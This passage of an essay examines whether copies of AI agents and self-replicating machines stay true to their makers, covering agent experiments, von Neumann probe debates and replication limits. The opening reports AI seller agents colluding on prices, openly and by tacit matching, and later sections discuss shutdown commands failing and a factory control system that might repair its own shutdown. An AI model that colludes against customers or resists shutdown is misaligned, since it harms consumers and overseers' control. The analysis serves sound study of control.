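The agents cooperated much better when cooperating meant charging their customers more. The researchers had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit and each paying the same wholesale price of 10. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut one another until the price falls almost to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers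 removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

The sellers here need to act alike, because a cartel works when everyone charges the same high price. Agents that reason the same way can find that price with little discussion. But the machines on the building site have to do different things. Copies may therefore be good at fixing prices and poor at dividing up work, which is close to the opposite of what most owners would want.

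Copies with a common goal may also fail to pool what they know. In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all held favoured the worse option, while the facts favouring the better one were scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 per cent. No agent had a reason to withhold information, so this is good evidence for Hanson's claim that agents with the same values can still coordinate poorly.

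Copies can divide up work when the job splits easily. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. A group running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's discoveries were in parts of the code that the separate agents were not told to search, and in the parts that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. But only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the group found flaws that the separate agents missed.

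Building a single game was harder, because each agent's code had to work with the others'. Agents running the earliest models kept making conflicting changes and then abandoning them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly worked on one another's files and still got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

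### Who should inspect a copy?

Machines with the same design tend to respond alike to the same situation, which makes them predictable to one another and to their makers. This helps when they need to act the same way, but it is a problem when they need to take different roles. A shared design can also give them the same goal, but only to the extent that the design specifies it. Two perfect copies can still conflict if their owners give them different orders, if they have different local histories, or if their goal includes the word "my", which refers to something different for each copy.

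Makers who want copies to cooperate can write an impersonal goal, give every machine a number or a random source so that identical machines can take different jobs, and provide a way to settle conflicting orders that doesn't depend on the machines' willingness to cooperate. Machines of different designs could follow the same rules.

Inspection works better when the inspectors have different designs. Suppose an inspector overlooks a certain fault one time in a hundred. Three inspectors whose mistakes are independent will all overlook it only once in a million inspections. If the three are exact copies examining the same evidence in the same way, they will all overlook it one time in a hundred. Shulman's proposal for enforcing treaties between rival superorganisms avoids this weakness. Each inspection team would include copies from every side, and any member could raise the alarm on its own.

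## Could self-replicating probes be held to their task across a galaxy?

No one could supervise machines spread across a galaxy. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years wide. A fault report from a probe 50,000 light years away would take 50,000 years to reach its makers, and their correction would take as long to get back. If each generation of probes took 1,000 years, the probes would have gone through another hundred generations before the correction arrived.

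Von Neumann probes, which build copies of themselves at one star and send them on to others, would therefore have to keep to their task mostly unaided. Astronomers have argued about them since about 1980, usually to explain why none has turned up here. Every position in this debate about aliens depends on an assumption about how long machines keep doing what their makers wanted.

### Tipler's argument

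In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler used such probes to argue that we are the only intelligent species in the galaxy. His reasoning has five steps:

1. A species that wants to explore or make contact will eventually build a machine that can copy itself and make almost anything else.
2. It needs to launch only a few, because each probe builds the next ones from local material at no further cost to the makers.
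3. The probes will reach every star in a time that is short compared with the age of the galaxy.
4. There is no probe here.
5. So no such species has existed in the galaxy.

The third step rests on an estimate that a probe moving at about 100 kilometres a second would cross the galaxy in 300 million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), an article on a website about interstellar flight. Tipler gave a lower speed of 30 kilometres a second, at which the crossing takes a billion years, in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, an exchange of letters from March 1982. He assumed a 1,000-ton payload that would brake by rocket in the outer part of each system and mine asteroids or comets. He estimated that a probe would cost between 3 and 30 billion dollars.

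Stopping to build copies adds little time. If the stars are 5 light years apart and each stop takes 500 years, 20,000 stops add 10 million years. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so even with these stops, probes would have had plenty of time to cross the galaxy.

Self-replication keeps the plan's cost low, but travel time limits its speed. Suppose the number of probes doubles with every 5-light-year step outward. After 40 steps there would be about a trillion probes, but a sphere 200 light years in radius would contain only about 270,000 stars if they were spaced 5 light years apart. So from early on, most probes would arrive at stars that already had one, and what they did next would depend on their instructions. Michael Arbib's 1974 proposal allowed for this. *More Recent Developments* describes how his machines would copy themselves each time they travelled a fixed distance, which would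 keep their density constant as they spread.

Tipler has to assume that somebody wants to launch a probe, and that its descendants keep travelling and copying themselves until they reach the solar system. A lineage that no longer served its makers or tried to make contact, but still copied itself, would get here just as surely. His argument can therefore hold even if the probes' goals drift a great deal, so long as the drift doesn't stop the copying.

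Tipler expected the makers to stay in charge. *More Recent Developments* quotes his remark that a von Neumann machine "cannot become obsolete", because its makers can radio it instructions for building their latest devices. This is central control with an enormous delay, and it works only while the makers survive.

### Would anyone dare to launch one?

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) explains that they assumed a much higher rate of copying than Tipler had. On their figures, the probes should already have begun to consume a huge fraction of the galaxy's raw material. This is less fanciful than it sounds, because repeated doubling produces enormous totals. The galaxy's stars have a mass of roughly 10⁴¹ kilograms, and a 1,000-ton probe and its copies would match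 that after only about 116 doublings, if they could use the stars' material and never stopped copying.

Nobody has observed self-replicating probes. Sagan and Newman concluded that civilisations capable of building them foresee the danger to themselves and everyone else, and decide against it.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had made a similar case in his letter to *Physics Today*. He thought cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines. The altered machines might develop new motivations, compete with their makers for raw materials or even return to destroy them. He thought a wise society that launched probes anyway would keep them within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is about 3.3 light years), so the galaxy could contain thousands of separate spheres of probes, none of which reach us.

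Tipler had conceded in his original paper that probes might mutate. According to Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Tipler answered that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. They could build in restrictions so basic that any mutated copy would fail from the start. Wiley suggests that a checksum might be enough. This is a short number calculated from a file, and it almost always changes if the file does.

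Wiley also compares a runaway probe to a cancer. Populating the galaxy would take about 100 billion copies, one for each star, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime. If copying a probe is no riskier than dividing a cell, the chance of a runaway anywhere in the galaxy is about 1/100,000 of one person's chance of cancer. The comparison helps correct the idea that a galaxy is too big for reliable copying. But its assumption is generous, since cell division has evolved over billions of years and no machine has yet built a copy of itself from an asteroid. A runaway probe could also spread to the next star, whereas a cancer normally dies with its patient.

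Wiley also suggests that advanced probes would be at least as intelligent as people and would notice when one of their offspring was dangerously abnormal. If we can't imagine brilliant and wise human explorers turning into a cancer, he says, we should dismiss the scenario for probes too. But the intelligence that would help probes catch copying errors would also let them reconsider their mission. Wise human explorers might well decide, after a few thousand years, that other things were more worthwhile than exploring.

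The two sides disagree most about the instruction to stop copying where copies already exist. Tipler's argument requires it to be reliable enough that at least one civilisation will risk a launch, while Sagan and Newman's requires it to look unreliable and every civilisation to act on that worry.

It is a lot to ask that every civilisation refrain from launching probes. *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* discusses David Brin's "principle of non-exclusiveness", which is that alien species will not all behave alike, and a single exception is enough. Suppose that each civilisation has a 99.9 per cent chance of never launching a probe. If there have been 1,000 civilisations and they decide independently, the chance that all refrain is 37 per cent. With 42,000, a recent estimate of the number now communicating in the galaxy, it is less than one in a quadrillion. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey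 Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, adds that a civilisation is not a single decision-maker. Once the technology is good enough, a small group could launch a probe illegally.

Sagan and Newman's best defence is that the decisions are not independent, because everyone faces the same danger and can recognise it. This would make universal restraint more likely, though people have built many things they knew might destroy them.

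Tipler's answer weakens his own argument. A probe that reliably limits itself to one modest task per star would be much harder to notice than one that consumes planets, so more effective restrictions would leave us less certain that no probe is here.

### An order that outlived the war

Some machines might do more harm by keeping to their task perfectly. Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which he began publishing in 1963, take place long after a war between two alien races, the Builders and the Red Race. The Builders made the Berserkers to exterminate the Red Race. The machines did so, then exterminated the Builders, and have been crossing the galaxy ever since to destroy all life.

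Saberhagen leaves open whether the Builders failed to make themselves immune or a malfunction removed the safeguard. The first would be a mistake in specifying the goal and the second would be drift, but the Builders would have had trouble telling the difference. In either case, the exemption seems to have been the fragile part of the order, as it was for the American troops with their wrist tabs in "Second Variety".

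Berserkers replicate only as a group, as Butler's workshop does, because automated shipyards build the warships. Their goal is impersonal, since a dead planet counts as success whichever machine killed it, and they mostly cooperate. They even spare human collaborators, whom they call "goodlife", while these people help them kill others. Saberhagen gave the machines brains that draw on radioactive decay to make their moves unpredictable. This is sensible for a fleet built to a common design, because an enemy who understood one machine could otherwise predict the rest.

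Brin's paper "The Great Silence" (1983) treated the idea as serious astronomy. He argued that if even one civilisation had released such machines ("It need only happen once"), they could explain why nobody has settled the Earth and nobody is broadcasting. The machines would kill each species shortly after it discovered radio.

Saberhagen's machines have orders to destroy all life. Life has flourished on Earth for more than 3 billion years, and a machine with those orders and all that time to get here would presumably have come by now. Our survival is weaker evidence against machines like Brin's, which wait for radio, because people have been broadcasting for only about a century. A machine d light years away would detect our broadcasts after d years and, at a tenth of the speed of light, need another 10d years to arrive. We can therefore rule out only those within about 9 light years, a distance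 that includes only a handful of stars.

Brin's hypothesis is still hard to reconcile with Tipler's arithmetic. Machines with billions of years to spread should be present at nearly every star, including ours. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2013 that even Berserkers that copied themselves slowly would very probably have found and destroyed us already.

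Brin's order seems the more durable of the two. Killing a spacefaring species removes a competitor for raw material, so a lineage that keeps doing it may leave more copies. Sterilising a planet of bacteria uses energy and gains nothing, so a variant that skipped it would have an advantage.

### Probes that wear out

Perhaps probes do set out and keep their goal, but break down before they reach us. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, blames manufacturing errors. Machines cut, weld and weigh with limited precision, and a slightly faulty machine builds a slightly worse one. Wiley's checksum would not detect this decline because, as Kowald stresses, it can happen without a single bit changing in the probe's computer.

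Kowald illustrates the idea with what he calls a toy model. A probe of generation n works at a fraction S of its original quality, where

S(n) = 0.95ⁿ

so each copying loses 5 per cent. The number of years needed to build a copy is

T(n) = 425 / (S(n) − 0.1)

which is 500 years in the first generation, rises as quality falls, and becomes infinite when S reaches 10 per cent. That happens after 45 generations. With stars 5 light years apart and probes travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light, the lineage covers its first 100 light years in 29,000 years and takes another 114,000 years for the next 100. It never gets past 225.

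Kowald accepts that better quality control would prevent this, because above a critical level of accuracy errors level off, as they do in living cells, instead of accumulating. His main argument is that nobody would choose it. Extra checks slow down the copying, and makers who live for a few centuries, or even a few thousand years, want results from nearby stars soon, so the best design for them is a faster one that eventually fails.

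The argument is attractive because it does not require civilisations to agree to hold back, only to be impatient. But it has to hold for every civilisation, so it faces the same difficulty as Sagan and Newman's. The 5 per cent figure is also only an illustration. A lineage that crossed the galaxy in 5-light-year hops would need 20,000 generations, and it would stay above the 10 per cent threshold if each copying lost less than about 0.01 per cent.

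Longer flights would also let the probes spread further, because Kowald's model limits the number of generations but not the distance covered in each. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), an editorial in an astrobiology journal, reports an estimate by the engineer Alex Ellery that probes could colonise the galaxy in 24 generations and about a million years. The count is right if every probe makes two copies per generation and keeps working, since 3²⁴ is about 280 billion. After 24 generations, Kowald's probes would still be working at 29 per cent of their original quality. But 24 hops of 5 light years cover only 120 light years. To cross the galaxy in 24 generations, the flights would have to average more than 4,000 light years, which would take more than 40,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light. Fewer generations would mean fewer copying errors, but the probes would have to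 still work after flights of that length.

Kowald assumes that the probes "will never change their minds or question their mission". In this they are the opposite of Wiley's wise explorers, and they fail while still trying to do exactly what their makers asked.

### Probes that eat other probes

The richest source of refined metal a probe can find in a solar system may be another probe. In a letter in the same issue of *Physics Today*, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted that probes would eventually start to cannibalise one another. They thought the only question was how long the mechanism for recognising siblings would last. In 2005, Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand proposed that such predators might explain why we see no probes.

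Forgan tested this with equations that ecologists use to model predators and prey. He placed 500 stars in the part of the galaxy thought most suitable for life and linked each to its neighbours so that probes could travel between them. The original probes multiply until they approach a limit of 20,000 per star. Predators multiply by eating the originals and die out without them. When conditions are the same at every star, the numbers at first rise and fall about every 9 million years, then stabilise. With his standard values, each star then has about 1,000 originals and 430 predators. When growth rates, limits or the flow of probes vary from star to star, the totals keep rising and falling, but many originals still survive.

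In the steady case, predation therefore keeps the originals 95 per cent below their limit but still leaves a thousand around every star. Forgan concludes that predation doesn't solve the puzzle. He had to choose all the rates himself, so the exact numbers mean little, but they reflect a general pattern in which predators that depend on their prey starve before they can wipe it out.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object that a mutant probe would not depend on its prey. A fox can't eat grass, but a probe that has started eating other probes can still mine asteroids. With x for the number of originals and y for the number of predators, their equations are

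dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy + (A − γ)y + Bx

Here the originals copy themselves at rate α and mutate into predators at a small rate B. The predators destroy originals at rate β, gain δ from each encounter, copy themselves from ordinary material at rate A, and die at rate γ.

The originals decline whenever y is greater than (α − B)/β. In Forgan's model, the predators would then run short of food and the originals would recover. But if A is greater than γ, the predators keep multiplying however few originals remain, so y rises above that level and stays there. The originals die out and the mutants spread in their place, until new mutants presumably replace them.

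This doesn't affect Tipler's argument, since the galaxy still fills with probes, but it matters a great deal to the makers because none of those probes is the kind they launched.

Makers might want to fit probes with a code that disables any copy that has mutated too far. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues recommend against this because exponential growth is "the wanted behavior". They warn that linking foraging to self-recognition could produce predators that eat only the original probes, and the total number of probes would then stop growing exponentially. This advice suits only makers who want as many probes as possible. Makers who wanted a survey of the galaxy would gain nothing from a vast population of machines that had stopped surveying.

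Both models also leave out distance, which matters at the edge of the expansion. In Chen and colleagues' equations, every predator can reach every original, as if they were all around one star. Wiley points out that the originals are always moving outward at full speed. Predators start later and further back, and they also have to stop to build copies, so they can't easily catch up. A predator that did catch up in one direction would leave the originals spreading in all the others. With distance included, the originals could lose the interior of the galaxy but survive at the edge of the expansion.

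### The advantage of getting there first

A mutant probe could also arise at the frontier, where it wouldn't have to catch up from behind. In "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998), Robin Hanson asked what colonists would be like after a long expansion, whatever their founders had intended. Colonists at each stop decide how long to stay, how many seeds to send out and how fast to send them. The lineages whose choices get them to new places soonest will make up the frontier. Hanson argued that this selection lets us predict how frontier colonists behave without knowing the preferences of the species that sent them.

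Suppose every probe spends 500 years building copies and 50 years flying to the next star, 5 light years away. The original design also first surveys each system for 100 years, so a full step takes it 650 years. A variant that skips the survey takes 550. By the time the original probes have travelled 5,000 light years, the variant is about 900 light years ahead. It can occupy each system and take the best material before the original probes arrive, without attacking them or making more copies per star.

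This is a serious problem for anyone who wants probes to do a job as well as spread. Any time or material a probe spends on the job puts it at a disadvantage at the frontier, and spreading across a galaxy would take thousands of generations, during which a variant that skips the job could appear. In this example, the makers could reduce the disadvantage by having each probe send its copies on before it surveys, so that the survey doesn't slow the frontier. Many tasks could be done in this order, although the parent would then learn what a system was like too late to warn its offspring.

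Exact copying would prevent faster variants from appearing, but other civilisations could still launch faster probes, and a lineage that copied itself exactly could not evolve to match their speed.

### Launching everything from home

In "Eternity in Six Hours" (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg proposed a scheme that avoids most of these generations. A civilisation would take Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, then use the energy to launch a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. They thought the whole effort might take 32 years. The probes would copy themselves after they arrived, but since each would come straight from home, few generations would separate any machine from the original.

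The same approach could work within one galaxy. The makers could build 100 billion probes at home, which takes 37 doublings, inspect them all, and send each star one probe that cannot copy itself. Tipler and the astronomer Frank Drake agreed in *Physics Today* that a 1,000-ton probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light has about 10²¹ joules of kinetic energy. For 100 billion probes, that makes 10³² joules, which the Sun gives off in about three days. Waste and braking would add a good deal to the energy needed.

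Such a fleet has no frontier for faster variants to take over, and no copying errors after launch. A probe could still change through learning or damage on a voyage of up to a million years, but it couldn't pass the change on. Tipler's second step was persuasive because the makers had to build only a few probes. Almost any advanced species could do that, but only one that had already harnessed its star could build 100 billion at once.

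### How much does an empty sky tell us?

Sagan's best-known reply to Tipler, quoted in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, was that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence". Whether that is right depends on how likely a search was to find a probe if one was there. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a probe is somewhere in the solar system. Finding nothing lowers that to about 1 per cent if our searches had a 99 per cent chance of finding it, but only to 49.7 per cent if they had a 1 per cent chance.

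For most kinds of probe, the chance seems closer to the second figure. NASA's *Dawn* spacecraft visited Vesta and Ceres, the two largest objects in the asteroid belt, and found nothing artificial, but vast areas remain unexplored. Centauri Dreams' *Why Fill a Galaxy with Self-Reproducing Probes?* (2022) reports estimates of a probe's likely size that range from a small moon, through 1 to 10 metres, down to machines too small to see. Aliens who wanted our attention could easily get it, and Tipler imagined a probe building a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across in orbit. But a probe sent only to watch would have no reason to reveal itself.

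The silence is evidence against probes with some goals. In a 1983 passage reproduced in *Science Fiction and the Probe*, Robert Freitas pointed out that our observations exclude only civilisations with "rapacious, cancer-like, exploitative, highly-observable technology". Machines that convert every planet they reach into copies of themselves, or into paperclips, have evidently not reached our solar system.

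Beyond that, an empty sky is very weak evidence about whether machines can keep a goal. We would see one if probes were faithfully carrying out a discreet survey, if they had abandoned the survey and fallen silent, if they had worn out 225 light years from home, or if their makers had never dared to launch them. There may also be nobody out there, or the technology may be too difficult. The physicist Jonathan Katz complained to *Physics Today* that there was no evidence anyone could build machines that turn "rocks into rockets", and Marinko (2026), in *What the Comments Taught Me*, argues that physics is not the main constraint on such probes. All these explanations make an empty sky almost certain, so seeing one hardly changes their relative odds.

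Several explanations could also be true at once, with some civilisations too cautious, others too impatient and others too quiet. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* describes a proposal in which a set of explanations covers every civilisation, though no single one does. The set would have to keep covering every civilisation for as long as the silence lasts.

Finding one probe would show that someone has built them, but we would learn little about drift because we would have nothing to compare it with. Two probes from the same lineage, recovered at different stars, would be far more informative. If their stored instructions still matched after thousands of generations apart, that would be the first direct evidence that instructions can survive such a journey, though we would still have to check whether both probes were following them.

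## Can a self-replicating machine be given limits that hold?

Makers who can't supervise a lineage have to build in its limits before they release it. A limit stops machines from copying themselves whatever their goal is, unlike a capped goal, which only removes a reason to continue. Engineers have proposed at least five kinds:

| Limit | What it depends on | How a copy could escape it |
|---|---|---|
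| Generation counter | A mechanism inside every machine | The counter breaks |
| Missing part | Suppliers who can stop deliveries | The machine finds the part, makes it or does without it |
| Broadcast instructions | A transmitter that people control | The machine records the instructions |
| Shutdown command | A working receiver, and someone able to send the command | The receiver breaks, or the command never comes |
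| Hunters | Other machines that find and destroy strays | The copy hides, or multiplies faster than the hunters |

A random error can easily break a counter or a receiver, but it seldom gives a machine the new ability it would usually need to overcome its dependence on a missing part or a broadcast.

### When should a lunar factory stop growing?

NASA's designers wanted their lunar factory to grow under human direction. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) proposes that people reprogram it by remote control so that later copies could be better than the first. The 100-ton seed would have weighed about as much as four Apollo lunar landers, which the team thought NASA could plausibly launch.

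A large job needs few generations of copying. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports an estimate that a 100-ton plant would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells if it never copied itself. If each plant could copy itself in a year, twelve doublings would produce 4,096 plants, which could finish the job in another 18 months with no further copying.

*Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (von Tiesenhausen, 1982), a separate NASA report, proposes a control system for a whole field of factories. The system would stop growth when the field reached its planned capacity and reprogram any factory that had mutated. The first factory would keep the supervisory program and give its copies only the subordinate programs. People could then change the plan in one place, but a copy that lost contact would have only its own preset limit to stop it.

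Von Tiesenhausen also suggested that factories could dismantle their replication machinery when they no longer needed it. This is stronger than an instruction to stop, because a factory without the machinery can't copy itself even if its program changes. But he wanted factories to be able to convert part of their production plant back into replication machinery if more growth was needed, which weakens the limit.

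In his design, the basic task of each factory's control system is to keep the factory fully working, and this normally overrides everything else. Designers would have to keep the system from treating a shutdown as a fault and repairing it. He didn't specify when people would intervene.

Lack of space would slow the factories even if every control failed. If each factory builds its copies beside itself, those in the middle soon have no free sides. For one square layout, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the number of factories after n rounds of copying as

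2n² − 6n + 8

This equals 2ⁿ in the third and fourth rounds and then falls below it. The field would need 47 rounds, instead of 12, to pass 4,096 factories. But growth would continue at the edges, and factories that could send their copies further away would avoid the crowding.

### Counting generations

Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, bases a replication counter on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten when a human cell divides. After about 50 divisions, the cell stops dividing. Ellery's machine would store its description in an array of small magnetic rings, with a tail of blank memory cells attached. Before each round of copying, the machine physically removes one memory cell from its tail, then builds copies with tails of the same reduced length, until the tail is gone and copying ends.

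If each machine makes two copies in each round, the population triples. A tail of 13 cells that loses one per round therefore allows 3¹³ machines, or about 1.6 million. Ellery prefers cutting off a cell to changing a stored number because cutting is more robust.

The tail limits only the number of rounds, so a second counter has to stop each machine after two copies per round. If that counter fails, the machine can keep copying itself, which Ellery compares to cancer. As a last defence, he proposes storing a computer virus in each machine. If the machine starts a third copy, the virus rewrites the machine's neural circuits so that they can only output their own settings. He considered setting every connection to zero instead, but stray metal whiskers might reconnect the circuits.

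The damage from a broken counter depends on where the fault is. Suppose the tool that removes cells breaks in a machine with five cells left. If the fault is only in that machine's body, its copies have five cells and working tools, so each starts a family that stops growing at 243 machines. The broken machine can add two such families per round for as long as it lasts. If the fault is on the tape, none of its descendants removes any cells, and after 13 rounds this one machine has given rise to as many machines as the makers wanted in total.

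A machine may also pass on faults in its body. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a warning from the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix that a badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same error, even though the blueprint hasn't changed.

In *The Third Millennium* (1985), a fictional history of the years 2000 to 3000 by Brian Stableford and David Langford, people send von Neumann probes to the nearest stars with a limit on their copying cycles. The probes explore and announce humanity's existence to anyone who meets them, an open-ended task that a probe can continue after it has used up its cycles. The limit also restricts how far the probes can spread. If stars were 5 light years apart, a limit of 20 generations would keep them within 100 light years of home. A counter that enforces the limit protects only against accidents, because the probes are partly meant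 to attract strangers, and a stranger who understood the counter could reset it.

### Parts the machines can't make

Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, propose several layers of protection for a lunar replicator, drawing on the Royal Navy's experience of air defence in the Falklands War. Two of the layers would each let people stop the copying by cutting off a supply. In one, people would ship salt from Earth, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon and the machines couldn't make the magnets for their motors without it. In the other, a central depot at the lunar south pole would supply tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium.

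Ellery's earlier paper *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls nearly complete closure the most critical issue for self-replication, so here he deliberately leaves a gap that an engineer would normally try to close. The NASA factory had a similar gap because it needed microchips from Earth.

Cutting off salt doesn't stop machines that already exist, and they keep copying themselves until stocks run out. Strays could then take salt from other machines, as Dneprov's crabs took metal, but this wouldn't increase the total number of machines the salt could support. Ellery and Eiben note that withholding salt wouldn't work on Mars, and that central depots would become bottlenecks as the population grew.

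A self-replicating machine would be safer if it needed an ingredient that doesn't exist in nature. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, recommended such artificial "vitamins" in guidelines reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. It also suggested giving machines termination dates and making their replication depend on broadcasts.

### Permission to copy and orders to stop

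In a broadcast design, the machine can build things but has to receive its instructions from outside, so it can't copy itself if its receiver breaks. A machine that depends on a shutdown command to stop it would keep copying itself after the same failure. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, controlling the lunar factory from Earth would have been a step towards a broadcast design.

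A broadcast therefore fails more safely, but it has the weaknesses of any shared controller, and a broken transmitter would stop even the copying people want. A machine could also escape this control by recording the instructions, though its designers could make this harder by giving it too little memory to store them.

In the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), Ted Faro's company sells military robots that build more robots and can use living matter as fuel. Faro has left out any back door so that no enemy can take control of them. When one swarm stops obeying orders, the company has no way to shut it down. Sledge made the same mistake with the humanoids in "With Folded Hands".

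The robots will destroy all life on Earth in little more than a year, and breaking their encryption would take decades. The scientist Elisabet Sobeck therefore designs an AI system, GAIA, to keep working on the codes after everyone has died. GAIA eventually shuts the robots down, restores the biosphere and brings back human beings. Centuries later HADES, a part of GAIA that has broken away, tries to wake the robots using the tower that transmitted the shutdown codes, but the heroine, Aloy, stops it. The shutdown had left the robots intact, so somebody had to protect the transmitter for as long as the robots remained.

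A back door would also have been risky, because an enemy might have stolen the key. The choice of fuel seems a worse mistake than leaving out the back door. If the robots had run only on something the company supplied, they would have stopped soon after the fault, even if no one could give them orders.

### How often would a limit fail?

If a limit fails once in a billion copies, a lineage that makes a trillion copies will produce about a thousand machines without the limit, and each could start its own lineage.

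Now give every machine two limits that fail independently, each once in a billion copies. The expected number of copies in which both fail is

10¹² × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million.

This assumes that both limits fail in the same copy. If the first failure is on the tape and nobody corrects it, every descendant inherits it, and then only the second limit has to fail. For a lineage that reaches a trillion machines in 40 doublings, the chance that any machine loses both limits rises to about 1 in 25,000. Checking both limits in every new copy, and scrapping any copy that has lost one, would bring the chance back to about one in a million.

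A design flaw shared by every copy invalidates both calculations. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the designers made a mistake that disables both limits, perhaps because both use the same power switch. The risk of a runaway is then at least one in a thousand, however rarely individual parts fail. A third limit that used the same switch would reduce the expected number of random failures to 10⁻¹⁵ but would not reduce the risk from the shared flaw.

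So limits that depend on different things, such as a counter in the machine and a salt supply on Earth, are better than several counters. Makers can look for shared flaws, unlike random ones, in the first machine before it copies itself. But they will find a flaw only if their tests reproduce the conditions that expose it.

### Why selection favours machines without limits

A limit stops a machine from making copies it could otherwise make, so once the limit takes effect, any machine that has lost it leaves more descendants than those that kept it. The thousand strays in the example would reach a trillion after 30 more doublings, while the number of machines that kept their limits would stay the same.

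Until the limit takes effect, a machine with a broken counter copies itself as well as one with a working counter. Broken counters therefore build up unnoticed, as errors did in the unscored parts of Hintze's genomes.

Harvesting creates an even more direct advantage for strays. Edward Moore recognised that his artificial plants would fill the oceans and continents if they kept reproducing. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, he suggested making them migrate "like lemmings" to places where people could harvest them. If the plants double every year and people harvest half, the number stays the same. But a plant that has lost the tendency to migrate escapes the harvest. If its descendants inherit the change, there will be about a thousand of them after ten years.

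Selection is less likely to produce an escape when escaping requires a new ability. A single copying error won't give a machine the ability to make selenium, for example. But a variant that needs half as much can make twice as many copies from the same delivery, so selection could gradually weaken a supply limit.

The Foresight guidelines recommend encrypting the blueprint to prevent useful variants from arising. Any copying error then scrambles the blueprint when the machine decodes it, so an error that might have disabled only the counter leaves the offspring unable to function. Encryption doesn't help with faults that arise after decoding, such as Phoenix's badly built arm.

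Ellery and Eiben would use error-correcting codes and stop the machines from learning by fixing the connections in their neural circuits. They acknowledge that circuits made on the Moon would vary slightly and need some adjustment to work properly. The makers would have to allow that adjustment without allowing the machines to learn anything else.

### Would anyone notice a runaway in time?

Eric Drexler described the best-known case of runaway replication in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He called this the "gray goo problem", though the machines need not be grey or gooey. He used the name to emphasise that machines able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass.

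In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) considered a machine of about 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds. He calculated that such machines could use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours if nothing slowed them down. Spreading on the wind from one place would take about a month, but releasing the machines at many sites would remove that delay.

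Heat is a stronger constraint. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of these machines releases about 100 megajoules. If they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, which he took to be roughly the threshold for immediate detection, they would need about 20 months to finish. Working faster would warm the Earth more and make them easier to detect. Even if they heated the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take about 12 days.

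In one of Freitas's examples, the machines let the average temperature rise to 27°C. They could convert 0.001 per cent of living matter in about two hours, before heat begins to slow them. The remaining 17 doublings take about seven months, which gives people some time to respond.

The result depends heavily on the 100-megajoule figure. Drexler thought a thousandth of that energy might be enough in theory, and the last doubling could then take under 20 minutes without boiling the water. Freitas knew of no design that efficient, and he expected that machines able to digest every kind of living matter would waste a lot of energy.

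Slow machines could also avoid being detected by the heat they produce. If they took ten years instead of 20 months, the warming would be less than 1°C. Freitas estimated that they would need to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of living matter a year to outpace regrowth. But people would probably notice the dying forests, and would have years to act.

They would still need some way to destroy the machines. Freitas proposed comparably sophisticated defensive machines, including some that would search the seabed for replicators. The replicators could be hard to find. By the time their heat became detectable, the lowest millimetre of seawater would contain about as many replicators as natural cells of similar size or larger.

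*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports Freitas's conclusion that effective defences should be feasible but would take significant effort. It also notes that the computer scientist Bill Joy objected to a worldwide shield. One concern is that hunters might have to copy themselves as fast as their targets, so they would need reliable limits too. If they could live only on strays, they might starve before finding the last ones, like the predators in Forgan's model.

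Freitas thought machines that could eat the biosphere were highly unlikely to arise solely by accident, because building them would take a long and deliberate effort. Ellery told Universe Today that he, too, wasn't convinced the scenario was realistic, and that replicators could spread only as far as their resources allowed.

Drexler came to regret the term "grey goo". In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), he and Phoenix argued that cheap manufacturing doesn't require free-living replicators. A desktop factory could use specialised machines fixed in place, with conveyor belts moving parts between them. It could help make more factories, but it couldn't move about, feed on natural materials or evolve through small mutations. To become grey goo, it would have to gain several abilities at once.

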